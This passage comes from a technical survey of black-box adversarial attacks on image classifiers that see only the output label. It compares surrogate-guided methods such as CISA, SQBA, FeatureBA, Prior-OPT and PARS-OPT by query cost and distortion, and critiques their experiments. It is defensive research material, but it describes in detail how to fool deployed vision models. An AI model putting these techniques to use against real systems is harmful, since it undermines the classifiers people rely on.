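With four surrogates, the modified attack needed fewer than 3,500 queries to match what HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT achieved with 10,000. Only the sampling changed, so the gain came from the later steps, not from a better start. It was far larger than in the Biased Boundary Attack, although the two experiments used different targets and surrogates.

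The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. VGG-19 alone improved the Boundary Attack, but the result was barely ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack's after 10,000 queries in the targeted test and well behind it after 1,000 queries in the untargeted test. Using all four networks was not always better than using fewer. After 1,000 queries in the untargeted test, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 together reached 7.53, as good as the full set.

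In the last row of the table, the surrogate supplies more ordinary attack directions, which raise the score of one other class and lower the score of the original class. With these, the attack did about as well at 1,000 queries as it did with the diversified directions, but then improved much more slowly. Tashiro and colleagues think that these directions approximate the gradient well at first, and that the search later slows because it has too few directions to explore. The usual fall in alignment during a search would also produce this pattern.

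### CISA: handing over after a transfer attack

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to run a transfer attack and then improve the result with a label-only search. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, give a theoretical reason for doing this. They assume that a larger random change is more likely to fool the target, and that each query tests a random distance below the current one. Under these assumptions, if two searches start at different distances from the photo, the one that starts closer has the lower expected distortion after every query.

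Their formula leaves out queries that fail and so leave the distortion unchanged. Including them does not overturn the result. Let $\rho(a)$ be the probability that a change of length $a$ fools the target. The expected distortion after one query from distance $\lambda$ is then

$$E(\lambda)=\lambda-\frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^{\lambda}(\lambda-a)\,\rho(a)\,da,$$

and its slope with respect to $\lambda$ always lies between one half and one. A start that is closer by 1 therefore leaves an expected lead of between 0.5 and 1 after the first query. The lead survives but generally shrinks. The model considers only distance, so it cannot detect a transferred picture that lies close to the photo but in a narrow adversarial pocket with little room for improvement.

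Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling*, developed this approach into CISA, which Zheng and colleagues' benchmark ranks first among label-only attacks. It works in two phases:

1. CISA estimates how far away the decision boundary is, uses this to set the step size, and runs a transfer attack on the surrogate to make an intermediate adversarial picture.
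2. It spends the remaining queries on reducing the distortion by random sampling, with larger changes to some pixels than to others. It also relaxes the rule that decides when the search moves to a new picture.

An example in the published code attacks Inception-v3 with a ResNet surrogate and 1,000 queries per picture.

The surrogate can still influence the second phase indirectly. In the 2020 attack by Shi, Han and Tian, the spread of the random change at each pixel is proportional to the size of the change already there, so the pixels that the transfer attack altered most continue to receive the largest changes. The attack also shifts its sampling away from directions that have just failed. The benchmark rank therefore applies to the whole combination, and we can't tell from it how much of CISA's advantage comes from its starting point.

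### SQBA: a surrogate gradient until it stops helping

SQBA uses a surrogate to find its starting point and to take its first steps. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, designed it for budgets of at most 1,000 queries. The attack first changes the photo along the surrogate's gradient, then uses binary search to find the target's decision boundary on that line.

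The next step needs a sideways direction, but the surrogate's gradient at the clean photo points almost straight along the line to the surrogate's adversarial picture. Park and colleagues measured gradients along this line and found that their direction changes quickly and is already nearly perpendicular to the line about a fifth of the way along. SQBA therefore computes surrogate gradients at several points from there onwards, tries them on the target, and keeps the one that brings the picture closest to the photo while the label stays wrong.

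The direction for each step is

$$\beta\,p+(1-\beta)\,e,$$

where $p$ is the chosen surrogate gradient and $e$ is an estimate from labels in the style of HopSkipJumpAttack, both scaled to length 1. Although the formula allows a mixture, $\beta$ is only ever 1 or 0. The attack begins with $\beta=1$ and sets it to 0 when the usable step becomes short, which suggests that the surrogate has led the search into a local minimum.

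Park and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 photos per target. An attack succeeded if the $\ell_2$ norm of the change was at most a tenth of the photo's norm. For a photo whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, the limit is about 19.4. The table gives success rates on VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate for the last two attacks.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT | Biased Boundary Attack | SQBA |
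|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 11.4% | 6.3% | 65.5% |
| 250 | 10.2% | 13.6% | 9.0% | 69.2% |
| 500 | 24.0% | 14.4% | 22.7% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 40.8% | 15.7% | 40.6% | 80.9% |

The paper reports that at 100 and 250 queries, SQBA succeeded about five times as often as the other attacks on three of the four targets (VGG-16, EfficientNet-b3 and a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18). On the fourth, a CIFAR-10 version of MobileNet-V2, it succeeded about 2.6 times as often as the best of the others. By 1,000 queries, the success rates on that target were 98 per cent for SQBA and 86 per cent for the next best attack.

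Most of SQBA's lead appears within the first 100 queries. After that, its progress looks much like HopSkipJumpAttack's. Of the VGG-16 photos that each attack had not yet solved at 250 queries, SQBA solved 38 per cent by 1,000 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack solved 34 per cent. SQBA's unsolved photos were probably harder, so its later steps may be somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the starting picture from the effect of the few surrogate-guided steps that follow it. Running HopSkipJumpAttack from SQBA's starting picture would separate them. The comparison with the Biased Boundary Attack is particularly uneven, because Park and colleagues started that attack from random noise even though its surrogate could have produced a better starting picture.

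### FeatureBA: repeating a transfer attack

*FeatureBA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) receives only labels from the target, but it does not search along the decision boundary. It generates a complete adversarial picture on a surrogate and submits it to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attack changes its settings and submits a new picture.

To make each picture, FeatureBA picks one of the surrogate's internal layers and measures how much each feature there contributes to the output, averaging over copies of the layer with some features randomly blanked out. It then changes the photo to suppress the important features and strengthen the others. Its settings are the layer, the number of copies and the probability of blanking out a feature. A failed query rules out one combination of these settings but doesn't show in which direction to correct the picture.

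With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and an $\ell_2$ limit of 15.21, FeatureBA averaged between 8 and 85 queries on seven ImageNet networks. SurFree averaged between 585 and 1,879, so FeatureBA used 90 to 99 per cent fewer. The abstract's figure of up to 99.73 per cent is less informative because it comes from an $\ell_\infty$ test on ResNet-34 in which SurFree's count was 5,000, the maximum Li, Tan and colleagues allowed.

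These averages cover 100 successful pictures per network. They leave out photos on which the attack runs out of settings to try, so they may understate the number of queries it needs. FeatureBA also aims only to bring the distortion under a chosen limit, whereas SurFree keeps reducing it.

An ablation suggests that the details of the feature weighting matter little. Without gradients to identify important features, the attack needed 53 queries instead of 45 on ResNet-152, and 72 instead of 71 on DenseNet-201. Most of the saving presumably comes from transfer itself and from having several attempts. A fairer test would compare FeatureBA with an ordinary transfer attack that can also retry with different settings.

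Retrying was less effective in face recognition, where FeatureBA averaged 348 queries at an $\ell_2$ limit of 10.86 and 329 at three times that limit. This small difference may mean that the number of queries depends mainly on how soon the attack happens to reach a suitable combination of settings.

### When the surrogate's gradient is wrong

A constant weight does more harm when the surrogate points the wrong way than when it is uninformative. In the Biased Boundary Attack with $w=0.5$ on a flat boundary, the surrogate's direction and the random direction are almost perpendicular and contribute equally to the length of the move. If the alignment is zero, the surrogate's contribution is wasted and each move goes about 71 per cent as far in the random direction as it would without the surrogate, so the search slows down but continues.

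If the alignment is instead −0.02, the surrogate has about ten times as much effect as the random part, because a random direction in a 299 by 299 pixel picture typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the true gradient. Nearly every candidate then moves out of the adversarial region, and after each failure the surrogate supplies the same misleading direction again. The random part would match the surrogate's effect only if $w$ were about 0.09.

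Brunner and colleagues expect a poor surrogate to only slow the attack, and on average it did no worse than that in their tests. But on one photo of a cello, the surrogate alone gave a worse result than plain noise. They advise lowering $w$ when transfer is poor, but the attacker has to judge transfer before the attack and then use the same $w$ for every photo.

In output-diversified sampling, a surrogate with negative alignment is as useful as one with positive alignment, because reversing all the class weights reverses the direction, and both versions are equally likely. However, every direction lies in the space spanned by the surrogate's class gradients. With 1,000 classes, that space has at most 1,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. The attack adds no pixel noise, so it can't search outside this space, even when little of the target's gradient lies within it.

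Tashiro and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they added their sampling to SimBA, a score-based attack. The target was a hardened ResNeXt-101.

| Surrogate | Success rate | Average queries | Median distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 2,824 | 6.38 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 80% | 4,337 | 10.15 |
| Hardened ResNet-152 | 98% | 1,066 | 4.93 |
| Both | 98% | 1,304 | 5.62 |

The attack performed worse with the ordinary surrogate than with none. Adding a suitable surrogate recovered most of the loss, because half of the directions then came from a network that resembled the target. An attacker who knows little about the target can therefore reasonably use several different surrogates as a precaution, though this is somewhat less efficient than knowing which one to use.

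SQBA has a more direct safeguard, since it stops using the surrogate when progress slows. This probably explains why it did no worse than HopSkipJumpAttack on two hardened CIFAR-10 networks, even though its ordinary surrogates were a poor match for them. With 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 22.5 and 31.9 per cent of photos, compared with 22.1 and 27.6 per cent for HopSkipJumpAttack.

The switch can discard useful information. Afterwards, SQBA estimates the gradient from only $10\sqrt{t+1}$ random pictures at step $t$, or about 33 at step 10. By Ma and colleagues' formula, an estimate from 33 signs on an ImageNet picture has a cosine of about 0.012 with the true gradient. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.02 would still be more accurate, and combining the two would be better than using either alone.

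CISA limits the damage from a poor surrogate by relying on it mainly at the beginning. If the transfer attack produces a poor starting point, the search has farther to go, but surrogate gradients don't keep pushing it in the wrong direction. FeatureBA is the least protected, because changing the layer or masking probability still produces an image designed to fool the same surrogate. Li, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that FeatureBA may work less well when the target's architecture is very different from the surrogate's.

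### DBA-GP: gradient priors without a surrogate

DBA-GP, the attack in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), uses two gradient priors but no surrogate. It takes one prior from the photo under attack and the other from its own earlier estimates. It therefore belongs with QEBA and other attacks that use labels alone.

The first prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients if their colours are similar. DBA-GP smooths each random direction with a filter that averages nearby values, but very little across edges in the original photo. On the cat photo, it would smooth the changes within the fur and the background, but hardly at all across the outline between them.

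The second prior uses gradient estimates from earlier steps. HopSkipJumpAttack already moves as far as it can along each estimated gradient, so Liu and colleagues argue that repeating a similar direction gains little. DBA-GP takes the estimates from the previous five steps, keeps those that came from nearby images and resemble the new estimate, and subtracts their average from twice the new estimate. In an ablation on handwritten digits, each prior helped on its own, and the two worked best together. Adding the earlier estimates instead of subtracting a selected set made the attack worse.

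In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photos, DBA-GP's mean squared change per colour value was 0.0056 after 3,000 queries, half of QEBA's 0.0112. After 5,000 queries, DBA-GP succeeded on 48 per cent of pairs and QEBA on 36 per cent, with a success threshold equivalent to an $\ell_2$ distortion of 12.3. On VGG-16, both succeeded on 36 per cent. Gains as large as those on ResNet-50 are a useful baseline for surrogates, because an attacker can get them without finding a second network.

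### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

All the attacks above that use a surrogate assume the attacker already has one. An attacker who instead trains one on the target's labels uses up queries on the training, even if the surrogate then transfers badly. Liu and colleagues add that the training needs a very large set of pictures similar to the target's training data, which is hard to obtain in practice.

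The effort per photo depends on how many photos the attacker wants to alter. The output-diversified experiment with surrogates trained on other classes gives a rough idea of it. Tashiro and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on about 120,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. With these surrogates, the Boundary Attack had a lower median distortion after 5,000 queries than HopSkipJumpAttack had after 10,000, in both the untargeted and the targeted test, a saving of at least 5,000 queries per photo.

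The surrogates were trained on ImageNet's own labels. If an attacker had to query the target for all 120,000 labels, and these were equally good for training, the surrogates would save as many queries as their training used after about 24 photos. With a budget of 1,000 queries per photo, breaking even would take at least 120 photos, even if the surrogates made every query after training unnecessary.

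The same experiment also weakens the case for training surrogates on the target's labels. The surrogates were useful even though their 100 training classes did not overlap with the classes of the photos under attack. Output-diversified sampling can use such networks because it does not require the surrogate to recognise the original class. An attacker could therefore train surrogates on any labelled collection of similar photographs without querying the target. Using more surrogates helped here too. One gave a median targeted distortion of 20.46 after 10,000 queries, slightly worse than HopSkipJumpAttack, while five gave 8.39. Labels from the target are more likely to be worth the queries in fields where neither pretrained networks nor labelled data are publicly available.

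## Experiments with surrogates weighted by queries

Ma and colleagues tested two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photos and eight target networks. Prior-OPT uses queries to measure how closely to follow each surrogate, while Prior-Sign-OPT records only signs. Both use 200 directions per gradient estimate, as Sign-OPT does, so Sign-OPT serves as a baseline for the same search without a surrogate.

### The gain against Inception-v4

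The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distortions for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. The surrogate is Inception-ResNet-v2, and the row with two surrogates adds Xception. The images are 299 by 299 pixels, and an attack succeeds if its distortion is below 16.4.

| | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Success at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 48.2 | 23.3 | 8.8 | 89.8% |
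| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.4 | 20.7 | 14.2 | 68.8% |
| SQBA | 19.0 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 93.0% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 42.4 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 96.3% |
| Prior-OPT | 18.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 99.1% |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

With one surrogate, Prior-OPT needed about 3,200 queries to reach the distortion that Sign-OPT reached after 10,000. This threefold saving roughly fits the theory. If the progress of each step were proportional to the squared cosine, the saving would require an alignment of a little over 0.03, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.04 that other researchers measured between ImageNet networks.

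The Biased Boundary Attack did badly partly because Ma and colleagues switched off its Perlin noise and its mask. In Brunner and colleagues' tests, those two biases helped far more than the surrogate did. The row therefore measures the attack with only its surrogate, whose weight was set by hand (0.3 here).

Ma and colleagues also started every surrogate-based attack from an adversarial image that PGD had made on the surrogate. This separates the benefit of a good start from that of a good search.

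| | 1,000 queries, own start | 1,000 queries, PGD start | 10,000 queries, own start | 10,000 queries, PGD start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 38.8 | 26.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| SQBA | 26.1 | 22.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 82.0 | 23.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT | 49.3 | 22.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

When started from a PGD image, the four attacks reach similar distortions at 1,000 queries, which is only enough for about three steps of Prior-OPT. At 10,000 queries, the largest distortion is two and a half times the smallest. This suggests that distortion at small budgets depends mostly on the transferred starting image, and that how an attack weights its surrogate matters mainly once it has more queries.

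Prior-OPT itself ended slightly worse from the PGD start than from a random one, perhaps because the transferred image led it into a poor local minimum. But against GC ViT, with ConViT as the surrogate, the PGD start was still ahead after 10,000 queries (4.0 versus 4.5).

The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts for such small images. SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best there, ahead of Prior-OPT.

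### From one surrogate to five

Ma and colleagues added surrogates to Prior-OPT one at a time in attacks on Swin Transformer, a vision transformer. The distortion at 10,000 queries fell from 9.6 with one surrogate to 2.6 with five. The pattern was similar for GC ViT, another transformer.

| Surrogates | Network added | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries | GC ViT, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
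| 0 | – | 53.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | ConViT | 18.0 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | CrossViT | 13.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | MaxViT | 12.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | ViT | 12.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Much of this improvement comes from the kind of surrogate rather than the number of surrogates. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ConViT is a transformer with some convolutional features. With ConViT as its only surrogate, Prior-OPT reached 5.6 on Swin, so replacing ResNet-50 with ConViT accounts for more than half of the fall from 9.6 to 2.6. An attacker limited to one surrogate should therefore choose it carefully, but has no direct way of knowing which one matches a hidden target. Prior-OPT makes it fairly easy to use several as a precaution.

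Sign-OPT uses 200 queries per gradient estimate, and using five surrogates adds 67 to 115 more. Adding surrogates also brings diminishing returns. Against ResNet-101, distortion at 10,000 queries fell from 4.8 without surrogates to 2.2 with ResNet-50 alone, and four more networks lowered it only to 1.6. The fifth surrogate, SqueezeNet, brought no improvement at any query budget.

### When one surrogate is worse than none

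ResNet-50 was a poor surrogate for ViT, the original vision transformer. Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT at first but had fallen behind by the 5,000th query.

| Surrogate for attacking ViT | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ConViT | 11.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

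Measuring a useless prior's slope wastes queries, but this explains only part of the loss. Each step takes about 8 to 12 per cent more queries, and Sign-OPT with its query budget cut by that proportion would have ended at about 4.9 to 5.1. Prior-Sign-OPT measures no slopes, yet it also ended worse than Sign-OPT, at 4.9. Following ResNet-50 early on probably led both attacks to directions from which further progress was slow. A measured weight can show how useful a surrogate is for the next step, but not whether that step leads towards a good minimum.

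The effect was stronger in targeted attacks on ViT. After 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached 8.3, while Prior-OPT reached 11.1 with ResNet-50 and 12.7 with both surrogates. Ma and colleagues suspect that the binary searches use too many queries. But two priors add only about 12 to 18 per cent to the queries per step, which seems too few to explain the gap, since Sign-OPT had already reached 12.7 after about 11,600 queries. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 7.5 with the same two surrogates, so Prior-OPT seems to have stalled because it followed the surrogates too closely.

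Surrogates were also less reliable under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 prior did not beat Sign-OPT on average $\ell_\infty$ distortion against any of the three transformers, although Ma and colleagues write that both of their attacks do better than Sign-OPT on this measure. On ViT, for example, the average distortion was 0.123 for Prior-OPT and 0.064 for Sign-OPT. Adding ConViT put Prior-OPT ahead only on Swin, and only narrowly (0.120 against 0.128).

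### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT: adding momentum

Xu and colleagues changed how the search moves between gradient estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, borrows from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one, in the direction of earlier steps. The search can then correct its course before it overshoots.

ARS-OPT keeps two vectors, the current direction $\theta_t$ and a momentum vector $m_t$ that accumulates past gradient estimates. Both start at the same direction. Each step has three parts:

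1. The attack forms a lookahead direction between the two, $\tilde\theta_t=(1-a_t)\theta_t+a_t m_t$, where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1.
2. At $\tilde\theta_t$ it collects 200 signs, adds them up as in Sign-OPT, and measures the slope of $g$ along the result by binary search. This gives a cautious estimate $g_1$, which contains only the part of the gradient that the attack has found, and a rescaled estimate $g_2$, which equals the true gradient on average.
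3. It updates both vectors:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\tilde\theta_t-\frac{1}{\hat L}\,g_1,\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t-\frac{\zeta_t}{a_t}\,g_2.$$

Here $\hat L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of $g$ changes, and $\zeta_t$ grows with the accuracy of the estimate. The published algorithm has no line search, so at 12 queries per binary search, a step takes 224 queries instead of Sign-OPT's 272. However, the attacker has to choose $\hat L$ without being able to measure it directly.

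PARS-OPT adds surrogate priors. Its $g_1$ is the Prior-OPT estimate, which uses a measured slope for every prior. Its $g_2$ keeps those slopes and scales up only the random part. At every step, the attack measures more slopes to set $\zeta_t$, which grows with the share of the gradient's squared length that the priors capture.

### What the convergence theorem promises

For an idealised version of the algorithm, Xu and colleagues prove that

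$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(g(\theta_T)-g(\theta^*)\big)\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sqrt{\zeta_t}\Big)^{2}\right]\le g(\theta_0)-g(\theta^*)+\frac{\kappa_0}{2}\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best direction and $\kappa_0$ is a positive constant that the attacker chooses. If $\zeta_t$ stays constant, the sum grows in proportion to $T$, and the expected gap to the best distance shrinks like $1/T^2$. For a variant of Sign-OPT they prove only a rate of $(\ln T)/T$. More accurate priors raise $\zeta_t$ and so tighten the bound.

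The theorem assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex. A boundary distance cannot strictly satisfy this wherever its gradient is nonzero. Since $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, $\theta^{\top}\nabla g=0$. Differentiating this gives $H\theta=-\nabla g$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and hence $\theta^{\top}H\theta=0$. If $g$ is convex, this requires $H\theta=0$, and therefore $\nabla g=0$.

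The assumption makes more sense if the attacker compares only directions whose component along the shortest route is fixed. For a flat boundary at distance $r$, the boundary distance is then the convex function $r\sqrt{1+\|u\|^2}$, where $u$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to that route. The theorem may therefore apply to the last part of a search, near a single minimum, but it does not rule out getting stuck in a bad local minimum.

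The fast rate also sets in too late to help these attacks. Without priors, $\sqrt{\zeta_t}$ equals the expected squared cosine divided by $\sqrt{\hat L}$, or about $0.00085/\sqrt{\hat L}$ for a 224-by-224 image. With $\kappa_0=\hat L$, the large bracket takes about 2,360 steps, or more than half a million queries, to grow from 1 to 2. An attack with 10,000 queries takes only about 45 steps, so the support for momentum has to come from the experiments.

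In those experiments, ARS-OPT did better than Sign-OPT on only some target models. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, it reached 7.2 on Swin, compared with 9.9 for Sign-OPT, but was slightly worse on Inception-v4 (9.3 against 8.8). Its clearest gains were in targeted attacks, where it reached 7.0 on Swin after 20,000 queries, compared with 20.0 for Sign-OPT. The ablations cover the quantities in the bound but do not separate the effect of momentum from that of dropping the line search.

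### Surrogates against dimension reduction

Sign-OPT searches every pixel, but an attacker without a surrogate can still restrict the search to smooth changes, as QEBA does. Beating Sign-OPT therefore does not show that a surrogate is worth having. Ma and colleagues did not include QEBA in their 2025 comparison, but Xu and colleagues included it in theirs. They also tested versions of their own attacks, marked "-S", that draw random directions from a 56-by-56 grid. The first table gives mean $\ell_2$ distortions for untargeted attacks. The surrogates for Inception-v4 are the same as before, and those for Swin are ResNet-50 and then ConViT.

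| Untargeted | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEBA, no surrogate | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S, no surrogate | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.1 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate | 14.0 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
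| PARS-OPT-S, two surrogates | 20.5 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 3.9 |

QEBA beat single-surrogate Prior-OPT on Swin at every query budget tested. On Inception-v4, QEBA did better at 2,000, 8,000 and 10,000 queries but worse at 4,000 and 6,000. Overall, using a single surrogate with a measured weight helped no more than QEBA's assumption that useful changes to an image are smooth.

PARS-OPT did better with two surrogates, giving the lowest distortion on both targets at every budget. Its advantage was largest early on. On Swin, it reached a distortion of 12.7 after 2,000 queries, while ARS-OPT-S needed about 3,700. It matched the final distortion of ARS-OPT-S after about 7,400 queries, a saving of 26 per cent. The saving would be 71 per cent if measured against the final distortion of Sign-OPT. Much of the apparent benefit of surrogates therefore depends on comparing them with Sign-OPT, which ignores the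 structure of images.

The same comparison turns out differently for targeted attacks.

| Targeted | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 65.2 | 16.3 | 44.9 | 20.0 |
| QEBA, no surrogate | 58.3 | 9.3 | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| ARS-OPT-S, no surrogate | 59.2 | 7.4 | 34.8 | 3.8 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 42.6 | 18.0 | 39.6 | 18.3 |
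| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 43.9 | 12.3 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| PARS-OPT-S, two surrogates | 55.3 | 8.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |

On Swin, ARS-OPT-S had the lowest distortion from 2,000 queries onwards, and adding two surrogates to it raised the final distortion from 3.8 to 4.8. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT had the lowest distortion up to about 8,000 queries, but its mean at that point was still 19.4, above the success threshold. After that, ARS-OPT-S was clearly better. Surrogates often have to be aimed at substitute classes, which probably makes their gradients less well aligned.

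The targeted results suggest that the binary searches are not the main reason Prior-OPT stalls. If they were, PARS-OPT should have stalled too, because it uses the same kind of gradient estimate and measures more slopes. Yet with two surrogates it ended at 6.9 on Swin instead of 18.3. These numbers better fit the explanation from Xu and colleagues, who credit the lookahead with reducing the risk of local minima.

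In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT-S, which combines surrogates with dimension reduction, had about twice the distortion of PARS-OPT. This is harder to explain, because in theory drawing the random directions from a smaller space should improve the random part of the estimate and leave the priors as useful as before. The step sizes or the rescaling of the random part may not have suited the smaller space. If so, better settings could produce a stronger attack than any in these tables.

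Neither paper tested output-diversified sampling or CISA, the top label-only attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, although Ma and colleagues discuss CISA. The tables therefore do not show that measured weights are the best way to use a surrogate.

### CLIP and adversarially trained targets

CLIP is a harder test of transfer because it learned from millions of captioned internet pictures rather than from ImageNet's labels. Both papers turn it into a 1,000-class classifier by comparing each picture with text prompts for the ImageNet classes. The surrogates are ordinary ImageNet networks. The table gives results for untargeted attacks with a success threshold of 12.3.

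| | Surrogates | Success at 2,000 queries | Success at 10,000 | Distortion at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 15% | 19% | 35.7 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 16% | 31% | 24.0 |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 | 36% | 66% | 11.6 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50, ConViT | 50% | 73% | 10.4 |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50, ConViT | 49% | 79% | 8.4 |
| Prior-OPT | Five networks | 63% | 90% | 5.7 |

Using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate more than doubled ARS-OPT's success rate, so a surrogate can help even when its training differs greatly from the target's. Going from two surrogates to five helped Prior-OPT more than adding momentum did. However, surrogates may help less in a real attack, because Ma and colleagues used only photos that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, and a real attacker would also encounter photos that a surrogate misclassifies.

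The CLIP comparison also leaves out dimension reduction, so the gap between 19 and 79 per cent overstates what an attacker gains from surrogates. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, uses no surrogates. It succeeded on 78.5 per cent of photos from another collection, ObjectNet, within 1,000 queries to a larger CLIP model. It was allowed a larger change to each photo, up to 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the two results are not directly comparable. They still suggest that Sign-OPT's results are a poor measure of how well CLIP resists attackers without surrogates.

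Both groups of experiments used hardened surrogates against targets hardened by adversarial training. Ma and colleagues attacked hardened versions of ResNet-50 and found that Prior-OPT did best with two such surrogates. Xu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, using one trained against changes of up to 4/255 as the surrogate, and their attacks again outperformed the others. These conditions are favourable because the target and surrogate share an architecture and nearly the same training, both of which an attacker would have to guess.

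Xu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using the same surrogate to attack a vision transformer hardened with MIMIR, one of the strongest published defences. They report that their methods again performed best. Some of those methods use no surrogate, so this overall result alone does not show that a mismatched surrogate helps.

### Replication and later work

The 2026 paper shares four of its five authors and its code repository with the 2025 paper. Where both papers report results for the same attack on the same target, the published distortions are identical, so the 2026 paper appears to reuse the earlier runs. It therefore adds to the 2025 evidence without replicating it.

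Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of Prior-OPT or PARS-OPT. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* comes from another group and warns that surrogate priors become much less useful when the architectures differ, for example between convolutional networks and transformers. This agrees with the results on ViT and Swin. But the paper compares DPAttack only with attacks that use no surrogate, so it does not measure the effect itself.

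*GuidedRay* likewise treats a pretrained surrogate as an additional resource and leaves Prior-OPT out of its tests. It takes its prior from photos of the target class instead. In one experiment on ImageNet, the attack raised each colour value of the original image if the value was higher in a reference photo, lowered it if the value was lower, and then increased the size of the change. Of these directions of change, 10.1 per cent reached the target class at some distance when the reference came from that class, compared with 0.5 per cent when it came from another class.

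Targeted $\ell_2$ attacks such as Prior-OPT don't have this difficulty at the start, because they keep the full difference between the two photos and the ray passes through the reference photo. Their performance may still depend on which photo they start from. Ma et al. and Xu et al. gave every attack the same reference photo for each target class, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how many queries an attacker could save by trying several photos.

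## Independent benchmarks of labels, scores and combined attacks

Almost all the query counts so far come from researchers who were introducing their own attack and chose its rivals, targets and settings. Benchmarks leave fewer of these choices to an attack's inventors. The 2025 version of BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, runs 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks on the same networks, allowing 10,000 queries per photo for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. When Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photos, each with one photo per class, the attacks kept the same relative order, although the number of queries for a single photo varied widely.

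### The gap on a common target

BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives exact query counts. The table below shows the average number of queries on ResNet-50 for the best attack of each kind. The leaderboard does not label its query tables by norm or goal, so these are inferred from the attacks that each of its tables lists.

| | Scores, no surrogate | Labels, no surrogate | Ratio | Scores and surrogate | Labels and surrogate |
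|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted $\ell_\infty$ | 65 (PPBA) | 203 (Sign Flip) | 3.1 | 38 (MCG) | 1,033 (CISA) |
| Untargeted $\ell_2$ | 323 (PPBA) | 487 (Triangle Attack) | 1.5 | 412 (P-RGF) | 256 (CISA) |
| Targeted $\ell_\infty$ | 490 (PPBA) | 1,982 (RayS) | 4.0 | 158 (MCG with Square Attack) | 1,866 (CISA) |
| Targeted $\ell_2$ | 2,076 (PPBA) | 4,268 (Triangle Attack) | 2.1 | – | 3,876 (CISA) |

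PPBA tries random low-frequency changes and keeps those that help. Sign Flip shrinks the current change and then reverses the sign of a random part of it. The attacks succeeded on 92 or 93 per cent of pictures in the last row of the table and on at least 99 per cent in every other row, so the averages cover nearly the same pictures. Without a surrogate, an attacker who sees only labels needs between 1.5 and 4 times as many queries as one who sees scores.

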